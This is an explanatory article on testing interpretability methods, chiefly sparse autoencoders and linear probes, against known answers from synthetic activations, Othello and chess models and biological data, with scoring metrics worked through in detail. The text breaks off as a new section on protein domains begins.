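# Testing interpretability methods on models where the right answer is known: games, proteins, genomes and synthetic data

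## Why interpretability methods need tests with known answers

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a neural network. Much of it assumes that a network trained to predict text or game moves forms internal concepts during training, and that a good method can find them. One of the most widely studied methods is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites the first network's internal state as a sum of a few items, called features, from a large learned dictionary.

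In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on a small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons and examined one dictionary of 4,096 features in detail. Many of the features look meaningful. One responds to DNA sequences written out as letters. Another responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the tokens (words or word fragments) in the training data, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. However, there is no list of the concepts that the language model uses to compare the dictionary with, so we don't know how many of the 4,096 features match those concepts or how many concepts are missing. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that would show whether the SAE was working and wrote that they "have yet to find anything satisfactory".

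Researchers can get around this by running the same method on a model for which at least a partial list exists. The rules of chess determine which piece stands on which square after any sequence of moves. Biologists have annotated many proteins and genomes. Researchers can also construct internal states from concepts they choose. In each case, they can count how many items on the list the method finds.

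### Activations, directions and superposition

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations. A layer with 512 outputs gives a point in a space of 512 dimensions, and a direction in that space is a particular pattern across all the outputs. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network stores each concept as a direction, and the distance along it reflects how strongly the concept is present. An activation x is then roughly a sum

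x ≈ a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ + a₃g₃ + …

where the g's are the directions of the concepts and the a's are their strengths, nearly all of them zero on any one input.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) defends the hypothesis partly by arguing that networks consist mostly of linear operations, for which directions are a natural storage format. The hypothesis may not hold everywhere. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), discusses language models that arrange the days of the week and the months in circles. No single direction captures such a circle, although a circle can also arise when a layer compresses several correlated one-dimensional concepts.

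Many neurons in a network are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things, which makes the network harder to read than if every concept had its own neuron. For example, one neuron in the model of Bricken and colleagues responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this by training a small network to compress five invented concepts into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When all five were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the concepts became rare, it represented extra ones at overlapping angles. This overlap causes interference, because a reading taken along one direction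 also picks up part of its neighbors. When few concepts are present at once, the stray signal stays small and a threshold can remove it.

Polysemantic neurons do not by themselves prove superposition. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive concepts, each of which predicts a different next token. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one concept and about 0.7 if it fires for two. The model therefore predicts better with a polysemantic neuron, even though no directions overlap.

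### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is meant to undo superposition. Researchers run the model on a large body of text and save the activations at one layer (Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion). They then train the SAE to convert each activation into a much longer list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and to reconstruct the activation from that list.

The encoder computes the strengths, z = ReLU(Ex + b). Each row of the matrix E tests the activation for one feature, b shifts the results up or down, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder then adds up the directions of the active features, x̂ = Dz + c, where each column of D is the direction of one feature, with its length fixed at one, and c is a constant offset. Training adjusts E, b, D and c to reduce the loss

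L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which increases with every unit of strength and has a weight λ that the researcher sets. Training uses no labels. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that the directions need a fixed length because the SAE could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

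For example, suppose a layer has two outputs and stores three concepts along the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. Suppose the SAE has learned exactly these directions, uses them in both encoder and decoder, and has no offsets. If only the first concept is present, with strength 2, the activation is (2, 0). The encoder takes its dot product with each direction and gets 2, −1 and −1. ReLU turns the two negative numbers into zeros, and the decoder returns 2 × (1, 0), which is exactly right. With λ = 0.1 the loss is 0.2, all of it penalty. But a strength of 1.95 gives a lower loss, because it adds 0.0025 of error and saves 0.005 of penalty. The penalty therefore pulls strengths below their true values, an effect known as shrinkage.

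When the first two concepts appear together, each with strength 2, the activation is (1, 1.73). Because their directions overlap, the encoder outputs 1 for each concept instead of 2, and the decoder rebuilds only half of the activation. Even with the correct strengths, the two features would have a total penalty of 0.4. A single new feature along (0.5, 0.87), halfway between them, rebuilds the activation perfectly with a penalty of 0.2. If the pair occurs often enough, training therefore favors a feature for "both at once", although the layer stores no such concept, so lowering the loss can make the dictionary less accurate.

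The original SAE uses the ReLU encoder and L1 penalty just described. Most later designs change how the SAE enforces sparsity. The Gated SAE chooses which features are active separately from estimating their strengths, and applies the penalty only to the choice. TopK drops the penalty and keeps a fixed number of the largest strengths on each input. BatchTopK fixes the average number over a batch, so some inputs can use more features than others. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature.

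The Matryoshka SAE addresses a different fault, which sparsity can cause. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark covering more than 200 SAEs, describes how an SAE can learn one feature for "pig" and another for "mammal, except pigs", because one fewer feature is then active whenever a pig appears. A Matryoshka SAE must rebuild the activation from the first part of its dictionary alone, then from a larger part, and so on, which keeps general concepts intact in the early part.

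The researcher also chooses the dictionary's size. Bricken and colleagues used dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 features on the same layer. A later dictionary for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features, of which roughly 12 million were in use. Shi and colleagues stress that these figures describe the dictionary and are not counts of the model's concepts.

### The linear probe as a yardstick

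To train a linear probe, the researcher first names a concept, such as "a knight stands on f3", then collects activations, labels each with the correct answer, and fits one set of weights that predicts the answer from the activation. The probe needs these labels and can only find concepts that someone thought to test for. An SAE needs no labels, but its features are unnamed, so the researcher has to work out afterwards what each one responds to.

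Probes and SAEs both look for directions, so a probe is a useful benchmark for an SAE. If a probe detects a knight on f3 almost perfectly, the information is present in a form that an SAE could in principle isolate, and an SAE with no such feature has missed it. If the probe also fails, the model may not represent the variable linearly, and the missing feature is little evidence of a fault in the SAE. Even a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the variable. Shi and colleagues note that broad families of input properties are linearly readable even in networks with random, untrained weights.

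The comparison favors the probe because it fits its direction to the answer, while an SAE has to reconstruct everything in the activation. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, add that a reconstruction carries less information about the input than the original activation. They review evaluations in which SAEs fail to beat simple supervised classifiers, including one with 113 text classification tasks, and argue that these results apply only to known concepts. In their view, the strength of SAEs is discovering concepts nobody specified beforehand.

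Discovering unknown concepts is a reasonable purpose for a sparse autoencoder (SAE), but it also makes mistakes hardest to notice. A researcher who doesn't already know the concept has no labels to check a feature against, and can judge it only by its apparent meaning. Tests with known answers recreate discovery under controlled conditions, because researchers train the SAE without the list of known concepts and then use the list to check its features.

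### What the substitute scores measure

Because there is no list of the true features in a language model, developers of SAEs have relied largely on indirect scores. The simplest is L0, the average number of active features per input, which measures only sparsity. Karvonen and colleagues point out in SAEBench that a dictionary of unlimited size could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active feature per activation, but it would be a lookup table and explain nothing.

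Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces:

1 − (mean squared reconstruction error) / (mean squared distance of activations from their average)

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no improvement on always guessing the average. The score weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, which can differ greatly from how much the direction matters to the model. Shi and colleagues recount a case in which an SAE used 593 features around a single high-variance direction, yet disrupting that direction barely changed the model's output after the first token. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence that good reconstruction doesn't mean an SAE has found the true directions. Several SAE designs reconstructed the paper's artificial activations well but found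 few of the directions used to build them.

Loss recovered measures how well an SAE's reconstruction preserves the model's behavior, rather than how closely it matches the activations. The researcher replaces the layer's activations with the reconstruction and measures how much worse the model predicts the next token. If the prediction loss is 3.0 normally, 10.0 with the activations set to zero and 3.7 with the reconstruction, the SAE has recovered 90% of the gap. Some researchers use the average activation as the baseline instead of zero, and the two versions are not comparable. A more basic limitation is that a reconstruction can preserve behavior even if its individual parts don't match anything in the model.

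Automated descriptions come closest to what someone trying to understand features wants. In the version Cunningham and colleagues used, a language model reads passages on which a feature is active and writes a description of the feature. The same model then uses only that description to predict the feature's strength on other passages. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual strengths. Among the first five features of one dictionary, "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

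A high score shows that the description fits the feature, but not that the feature corresponds to a concept in the model. Korznikov and colleagues tested this with an SAE, trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B, whose feature directions had to stay close to their random starting positions. Its descriptions predicted whether a passage would activate the feature with 88% accuracy, against 90% for an ordinary SAE. The restriction was severe, but it still left considerable room for learning, because each direction could turn by up to about 37 degrees in a space of 2,304 dimensions and the rest of the SAE trained freely. Since the restriction barely lowered the score, a high score cannot establish that the directions are the right ones.

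Different scores also rank methods differently. In SAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs did worse than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, but better on several tests of whether features separate distinct concepts. Karvonen and colleagues therefore treat good reconstruction at a given sparsity as necessary but not sufficient. Choosing between such rankings requires a case where the right answer is known.

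### From synthetic data to games and biology

SAEs are based on sparse dictionary learning, which goes back to work by Olshausen and Field in the 1990s. Tests with known answers are as old as the use of SAEs on language models. Elhage and colleagues used synthetic data in 2022 because they had no ground truth for the concepts in a real network. In the same year, Sharkey and colleagues generated artificial activations from known directions and measured how closely the nearest SAE feature matched each one. Cunningham and colleagues extended that work to real language models, and Bricken and colleagues described toy models with known answers as crucial to their early progress.

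With synthetic activations, researchers know which concepts are present because they put them there. The activations are built on the assumption that concepts are directions (the linear representation hypothesis), which is in doubt for real models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *SynthSAEBench* that if an SAE fails even when this hypothesis holds by construction, it is unlikely to work on a real language model. Their benchmark contains 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions, with correlations and hierarchies, whereas some earlier toy experiments had fewer than ten independent concepts. By this argument, failures on synthetic data are stronger evidence than successes. Even failures are informative about real models only to the extent that the artificial concepts resemble real ones in how often, and in what combinations, they occur.

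Board games let researchers test methods on the activations of a trained network instead of manufactured ones. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used models that had learned chess and Othello from lists of moves alone. Earlier work had shown that probes could read the board from the activations of the Othello model, OthelloGPT. A computer can work out the true position after every move, so the researchers could score each feature against facts such as whether a knight is on f3. By 2025 several groups had applied SAEs to models of proteins and genomes, where databases of annotated sequences can also provide known answers, though less completely.

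In games and biology, however, the known answer is a fact about the input. A model may predict well without representing every property on the researcher's list, and it may rely on properties the list omits. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their scores sensitive to researchers' preconceptions. If a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has no feature for a property, that counts against the SAE only when there is separate evidence that the model represents the property.

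## Choosing a domain and checking that the model represents the variable

A test with known answers involves two kinds of ground truth. Ground truth about the input is the correct value of a variable, such as whether a knight is on f3 after a given list of moves. Ground truth about the model is what the network represents and uses. A short program can work out where the knight is, but its answer would be the same even if the network had learned nothing.

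Researchers therefore need evidence that the model represents a variable before they can treat a missing feature as a failure of the SAE. The domain determines how easily they can get this evidence and how complete the list of known variables is.

### What is known in each domain

With synthetic activations, researchers know both kinds of ground truth exactly, including the direction and strength of every concept. The drawback is that the activations don't come from a trained network.

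In board games, the activations come from a trained network. Researchers know the exact state of the board but have to infer what the network represents. They do this mostly with linear probes and with causal interventions, in which they change the activations and check whether the predicted moves change as expected.

Biological labels are less complete. Labels for proteins and genomes come from databases in which curators record, for example, where a protein binds a metal ion or where a gene begins. A missing label can mean the property is absent or nobody has studied it, so a feature that responds to an unlabeled site may still be correct. For models trained on gene activity in single cells, researchers use pathway databases, which list genes that biologists believe work together, and perturbation experiments, which switch off a gene and measure how the activity of other genes changes.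 Perturbation experiments give causal evidence about the cell, but the model may have learned only which genes tend to be active together.

Board games provide some of the clearest evidence about what a trained network represents. Much of it comes from one small model, OthelloGPT.

### OthelloGPT

In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021), Toshniwal and colleagues trained language models on lists of chess moves and judged from the predicted moves whether the models kept track of the board. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues also looked for the board state in a model's activations.

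"Emergent World Representations" uses Othello, which has simpler rules than chess. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change color. A disc can change color many times, and the list of moves doesn't record these changes.

OthelloGPT has eight layers and 512-dimensional activations. Li and colleagues trained it to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal play. Each of the 60 playable squares was a token, and the model received no information about the board or the rules. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To test whether the model had memorized games, they trained another copy without any game that began with one opening move, which removed a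 quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

The researchers then trained probes to classify each square of the board as black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates above 20% at every layer, not much better than the 27% to 29% they had on a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes, which have an extra layer, had error rates as low as 1.7%. Their error rate on random weights was still about 26%, so the extra layer alone does not explain their accuracy on the trained model.

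A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses its representation of the board, so Li and colleagues also edited the representation. They picked a square and adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe's output for that square changed to a different state. They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting every legal move it missed and every illegal move it included. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06, a result that memorized games can't easily explain.

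*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the linear probes had failed because of the choice of labels. OthelloGPT codes a disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75.0% for "black", "white" and "empty". If the model had stored the board nonlinearly, as the earlier failure suggested, it would have been a poor test for SAEs, which represent features as directions.

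The choice of labels can determine whether a linear probe succeeds. For an occupied square, let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let p be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when m × p is +1 and white when it is −1. If the activations contain m and p as separate directions, a linear probe can read either one, but it can't recover the disc's colour from them because no weighted sum of m and p equals their product. A nonlinear probe can compute the product, which is why it succeeded with the original black and white labels. An SAE could likewise isolate every "mine" and "yours" direction and still score badly against those labels.

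The new labels also made editing simpler. To turn an opponent's disc into the player's, Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the activations at every layer. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about as low as with gradient descent. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

Other groups have reproduced these findings. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu report in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) that linear probe accuracy rises from 90.8% at the first layer to 99.5% at the sixth. Yuan and Søgaard extend the work to other architectures in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025).

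OthelloGPT represents more than which disc is on each square. Nanda and colleagues trained another linear probe to detect which discs the latest move had flipped, with an F1 score of 97%. They also found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct moves were sometimes readable at an earlier layer than the full board, and this became more common toward the end. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough to find legal moves when few squares are empty. Editing the model's representation of the board in late positions still changed its predictions as expected, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the model seems to use the board alongside some other method.

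### A chess model trained on human games

OthelloGPT learned from random games. Li and colleagues also trained a version on about 140,000 championship games, but Nanda and colleagues had little success applying their linear methods to it. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that this dataset was too small and trained chess models on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The models read each game as plain text, one character at a time, in standard chess notation ("1.e4 e5 2.Nf3"). A 16-layer model made legal moves 99.8% of the time, and an 8-layer model 99.6%. Karvonen checked 100 of the games the models had played, and by the tenth turn none matched a game in the training data.

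Linear probes classified each square as empty or as holding one of the twelve kinds of piece. They were right on 99.6% of squares for the larger model and 99.1% for the smaller one, compared with about 75% for networks with random weights. Always guessing "empty" would score at least 50%, because at least half the squares on a chessboard are always empty.

To test whether the models use the board, Karvonen chose a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted the direction for that piece on that square. Without the edit, only about 41% of the model's moves were legal on a board without the piece, mostly because it still moved the missing piece. With the edit, 92% of the larger model's moves and 90% of the smaller model's were legal. The edits were less precise than those in OthelloGPT; in one example, erasing a pawn also made the other pawns harder to read.

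The records of the human games also include the players' ratings, a known variable that the rules of chess do not determine. A linear probe on the larger model distinguished players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% when the model had random weights. Karvonen also derived a direction for skill. In games that began with 20 random moves, adding this direction to the larger model's activations raised the model's win rate against the weakest level of the chess program Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2%.

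### Floors, ceilings and headroom

A random-weights control shows how well a probe works on an untrained network. It doesn't show how much of the answer is obvious from the input. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe score with two reference points. The floor is the best score reachable from simple facts about the input, which the researcher has to specify. The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The distance between them is the headroom, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

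U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For a numerical variable T, the score is R², the share of the variation in T that the probe explains. If O stands for the simple facts, the floor is

1 − (average variance of T that remains once O is known) / (total variance of T)

The ceiling uses the same formula, with the full input in place of O. No probe can beat the true ceiling on average, because the activations contain only information that was in the input.

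In Othello, the ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. Garg's floor uses information about which player placed a disc on each square but never simulates any flips. It reaches an accuracy of 0.80, while always giving the most common answer scores 0.46. The linear probe for black, white and empty scores 0.74, so

U = (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30

The probe does worse than a method that ignores the central rule of the game. For "mine", "theirs" and "empty", the floor is 0.81 and the linear probe scores 0.99. Garg reports that it recovers 92% of the headroom between the floor and perfect accuracy (the rounded figures give 95%, but rounding can explain the difference). This score is strong evidence that OthelloGPT tracks the flips and represents the resulting board linearly. Garg's nonlinear probe for black and white recovered only 45% of the headroom, but it was much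 less accurate than the one Li and colleagues trained, whose best accuracy of 98.3% would correspond to roughly 92%.

Garg applied the same check to three well-known claims: that the Llama-2 models represent the coordinates of places, that language models represent whether a statement is true, and that a chat model represents its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. In each case, Garg computed the floor from the text alone, using short sequences of letters or words.

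| Known variable | Floor | Published probes |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places worldwide | 0.61 | 63–77% of headroom recovered |
| Coordinates of places in the US | 0.46 | 63–77% of headroom recovered |
| Coordinates of places in New York City | 0.33 | scores of 0.22 and 0.36 |
| Truth of number comparisons, trained and tested on the same kind of statement | 0.97–0.99 | little headroom left |
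| Truth, trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | score of 0.97 |
| User attributes | 0.92–0.98 | scores of 0.94–0.98 |

The results for place hold up for the world and the US but not for New York City, where the scores are below the floor or within its margin of error and could be explained by borough names and street numbers. Even for the world and the US, a surprising amount about a place's location can be predicted from its name. For truth, the convincing evidence comes from probes that work on a new kind of statement, because wording learned from number comparisons doesn't help in judging translations. The user-attribute probes do no better than a classifier that reads the conversation. A language model wrote these conversations to reveal the attributes, so the results can't settle whether the chat model represents its user.

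A probe can also score low because of the data. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies into one estimate, a task for which the floor and ceiling can be computed exactly. The best estimate gives each study a weight that depends on how much the true effect varies between studies, and the model has to infer this variation. When Garg moved the model to data dominated by sampling error, the R² of a probe for the total weight fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered 78% of the headroom before the change and 82% after it, so the drop in R² was not evidence that the model represented the variable less well.

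The headroom between the floor and the ceiling can disappear because the target no longer depends much on the hidden variable, which raises the floor, or because the input no longer reveals that variable, which lowers the ceiling. When there is little headroom, even a perfect method can score only slightly above the floor.

Headroom is especially useful in biology, where simple measurements can explain much of a score. Garg probed scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells, for how precisely a gene's activity can be estimated, which depends partly on how much that activity truly varies between cells. On one dataset, the probe had an R² of 0.81, but the amount of sequencing per cell alone gave a floor of 0.60, so the probe recovered 57% of the headroom. On another, the probe's R² was only 0.57, but the floor was 0.13, so it recovered a similar share, 52%. Across four datasets, the share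 ranged from 28% to 57%.

U depends on the choice of simple facts, and a richer set would raise the floor. For language models, Garg also had to assume a ceiling of 1, which can make U too low. A high U shows that the activations contain more than those simple facts, but showing that the model uses the information requires an intervention.

### Readable boards and unsound world models

A model may not have learned the rules reliably even when a probe can read the board and edits change the predictions. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that a high rate of legal moves is weak evidence of a coherent world model. They describe a simplified Connect-4 with seven columns of 1,000 spaces each, in which players drop discs until every column is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes legal moves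 in more than 99% of positions.

Their own tests use longer continuations. The compression test takes two lists of moves that lead to the same position and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two different positions and checks whether the model can tell which continuations are legal in only one of them. A continuation counts as allowed if the model gives every move in it a probability above 1%.

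OthelloGPT passed, scoring 0.98 for compression, 0.99 for distinction precision and 1.00 for distinction recall. The version trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27 on the same measures. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes could still partly recover the board from this version, with an error rate of 9.4%, compared with 26% for a model with random weights.

The compression score of zero probably overstates the problem. Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations for each pair of move lists and counted a single mismatch as failure. A model of expert play also gives low probabilities to legal but bad moves, which the test treats as illegal. But a simpler experiment supports the same conclusion. When the researchers randomly replaced 1% of the championship version's moves with other legal moves, only 66% of its games remained valid, and when they replaced 10%, only 5% did. At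 least 97% of OthelloGPT's games remained valid.

The gap was also large in a model that Vafa and colleagues trained on the shortest routes between points in Manhattan. Nearly all its predicted turns were legal, and a linear probe identified the current intersection 91% of the time, but its compression score was 0.10. When the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with the legal turns to which it assigned the lowest probability, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%.

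Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, searched for failures in 24 chess models. An attacking program played white and always chose the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. A model is sound if it always answers legal play with a legal move, and none of the 24 was. Against models trained on random games, the attack succeeded in at least 97% of attempts. Soundness is a demanding standard because one illegal move is enough to fail it. Even without an attacker, a model whose moves are legal 99.8% of the time would make an illegal move in about 14% of games in which it moves 75 times, if its errors were independent.

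In another attack, Balogh and Jelasity's program chose moves that maximized the error of a linear board probe. If the model relied on the board that the probe reads, these moves should have led to more illegal replies than random moves did, but they often led to fewer. For a model trained on 10 million random games, the attack succeeded 54% of the time, compared with 67% for random moves. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board they decoded has no causal role in most of their models. This seems to conflict with Karvonen's successful edits, but Balogh and Jelasity's probes read only the last layer, whereas the board was most readable at the sixth of eight layers in Karvonen's smaller model. A board that is readable at the last layer may be left over from earlier computation.

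OthelloGPT also gives some probability to illegal moves. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that the total rises during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58. This is compatible with the 0.01% error rate that Li and colleagues reported, because their rate counts only the model's top prediction.

Testing only on human games can miss errors in board tracking. In *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, Walker and Lyons (2026) trained networks to output the complete state of a chess game after every move, including castling rights and move counters, so the researchers didn't need a probe to read it. The largest networks, with about 40 million parameters, got the entire state right for 99.95% to 99.99% of positions in human games and 96.60% to 99.03% in random legal games of the same length. On full-length random games, one of these networks was right for only 61% of positions.

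Such models can still serve as tests for SAEs despite these failures. The model only needs to represent the variable in the positions used for scoring, even if it would break the rules in other games. Researchers should check this with a probe on the same kind of positions, because a result from human games may not hold for random ones.

### Conflicting rules and shared structure

Two studies from 2026 show how the variables in a model can differ from those a researcher would list. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained models on mixtures of standard Othello and variants with different rules. The same sequence of moves can be legal in two games but lead to different boards, so researchers know exactly where the games conflict.

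In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost discs in a trapped line. Many move sequences stay legal under both sets of rules for a long time, so a model needs to track both boards to predict moves well. The model used nearly the same directions for both boards, and directions from a probe trained on one game worked almost as well for editing the other. The directions differed mainly for squares where the two boards were likely to differ. Chawla and colleagues also found a small set of components in the fourth and fifth layers that influences which rules the model applies. Adjusting these components could raise the share of probability on moves legal only in standard Othello, relative to moves legal only in the variant, from 48% to 68%, or lower it to 1%.

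In another variant, players delete trapped discs instead of flipping them, and the rules allow many more moves. Out of 20 million random games under these rules, the researchers expected only about 19 to still be legal in standard Othello at move 10. When they gave the model longer sequences that were legal in both games, a probe could read the standard board with about 99% accuracy but the variant's board with only about 67%. Both boards can be worked out from the moves, but the model represents only the standard one well, so an SAE trained on these activations should not be penalized for missing the variant's board.

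Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, examined the directions in OthelloGPT itself. An ordinary linear probe has 192 of them, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states ("mine", "yours" and "empty"). Lee and colleagues instead trained a probe with one vector r for each square and one vector f for each state. The probe converts the activation into a matrix B and scores each combination as

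score(square, state) = rᵀBf

This probe reached 99% accuracy with 52-dimensional square vectors and two-dimensional state vectors. Edits based on it worked about as well as those based on ordinary linear probes, with almost no errors.

The result suggests that the 192 directions share some structure, but the compression is modest. Two dimensions are always enough to separate three states, and with 64-dimensional square vectors the formula could reproduce any set of linear probes. The evidence for shared structure is therefore that 52 dimensions are enough and that the arrangement of the learned square vectors partly reflects the rows and columns of the board.

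The known variables could also be listed by the two axes of the state vectors. The main axis separates empty from occupied squares, and the other separates "mine" from "yours". An SAE could capture the board with features that follow these axes, or with features that cover several neighboring squares. Such features would match few of the 192 combinations, so a poor match with that list doesn't by itself show that the SAE has failed to capture the board.

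## Scoring how much a method recovers

An SAE feature has a strength on every input, but most known variables are either true or false. To score a feature against such a variable, researchers first have to decide which strengths count as "true".

### From a feature to a detector

In their work on chess and Othello, Karvonen and colleagues count a feature f as active on an input x when

f(x) > t × f_max

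where f_max is the feature's highest strength in the dataset and t is a fraction between 0 and 1. If the maximum is 8 and t is 0.2, the feature is active whenever its strength exceeds 1.6. They try ten thresholds from 0 to 0.9, and the best one is usually 0.2 or lower.

Precision is the share of a feature's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that it detects. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

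F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This equals twice the number of correct detections, divided by the sum of all detections and all true cases.

Plain accuracy would be misleading because most known variables are rare. If a knight stands on f3 in 100 of 1,000 positions, a detector that never fires is 90% accurate, but its F1 score is 0. However, a detector that always fires gets a higher F1 score the more common the variable is. It scores 0.18 for the knight and 0.67 for a variable that is true half the time. An F1 score of 0.5 can therefore be good for a rare variable but lower than the score from always firing for a common one.

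AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the feature is stronger on a random input where the variable is true than on a random input where it is false, with ties counting as half. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) computes it by comparing every such pair of inputs. A perfect feature scores 1 and an uninformative one scores 0.5. AUROC doesn't require a threshold.

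AUROC doesn't depend on how rare the variable is, so it can be high even when most detections are wrong. Suppose a variable is true on 100 of 10,000 inputs, and a feature fires with equal strength on 90 of those and on 495 others. Its AUROC is 0.925, but its precision is 15% and its F1 score is 0.26.

### Coverage and board reconstruction

Karvonen and colleagues combine the scores of individual features in two ways. Coverage measures whether each known variable has a feature of its own. For a list of n known variables,

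coverage = (1/n) × Σ over variables g of [ max over features f and thresholds t of F1(f, t; g) ]

The score for each variable is the F1 score of the single feature that best matches it, and the method's overall score is the average across variables. Chess has 768 variables, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares, and Othello has 128.

Board reconstruction measures how well all the features together reveal the board. Using 1,000 games, the researchers find every variable that each feature detects with a precision of at least 0.95. One feature can qualify for several variables. On another 1,000 games, they predict that a variable is true whenever at least one of its qualifying features is active. They then compare the predicted and true boards:

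board reconstruction = (1/m) × Σ over positions x of [ max over t of F1(predicted board, true board) ]

where m is the number of positions. Empty squares don't count, so the score is 0 if no qualifying feature is active.

The two scores can differ widely. Suppose again that a knight stands on f3 in 100 of 1,000 positions. Features A and B each fire on 40 positions, with no overlap between them, and each is right on 38.

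| Detector | Detections | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 40 | 38 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| B alone | 40 | 38 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| A or B | 80 | 76 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

The knight contributes only 0.54 to coverage because coverage uses the best single feature. But both features meet the 0.95 rule, so together they detect the knight with an F1 score of 0.84. Karvonen and colleagues found many features that could produce this pattern because they respond to combinations, such as a white pawn on e4 with a white knight on f3. Such a feature is precise for both squares but misses every position where only one of the two pieces is in place.

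The 0.84 in this example scores one variable across many positions. The published board reconstruction score covers all the squares of one position and is then averaged over positions. If a board has 20 pieces, and the features correctly identify 17 and add one that isn't there, that board scores 2 × 17 / (18 + 20) = 0.89. Common placements therefore affect board reconstruction more than rare ones, whereas coverage gives a black queen on h7 the same weight as a pawn on its most common square.

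Board reconstruction can also score lower than coverage. On the property of whether a player could give check on the next move, the best single feature had an F1 score of 0.54, but reconstruction reached only 0.27 because few features met the 0.95 rule. Joining features with "or" also combines their false alarms. If 20 features all detect the same 38 knights, and each has two false alarms that no other feature shares, their combined precision is 0.49.

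The "or" rule also misses variables that can be identified only by combining two features. In Othello, a feature for "occupied" and a feature for "not the opponent's" would together identify the player's own discs exactly. Neither would be precise enough alone, so board reconstruction would use neither.

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) use a more selective rule for image models. They start with the feature that best matches a concept, then repeatedly add the one that best matches the cases still missing, and stop when the combined F1 score no longer rises. They favor precision over recall when choosing each feature because later features can supply missing cases but can't remove false positives. The method still joins features with "or", so it can't handle their example of a "striped belly" split into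 one feature for stripes and another for bellies.

### Recall per protein domain

Proteins are chains of amino acids, and many contain domains, which are sections with a recognizable structure or function. Database labels often cover a whole domain, but a feature may respond to only a few important positions in it.

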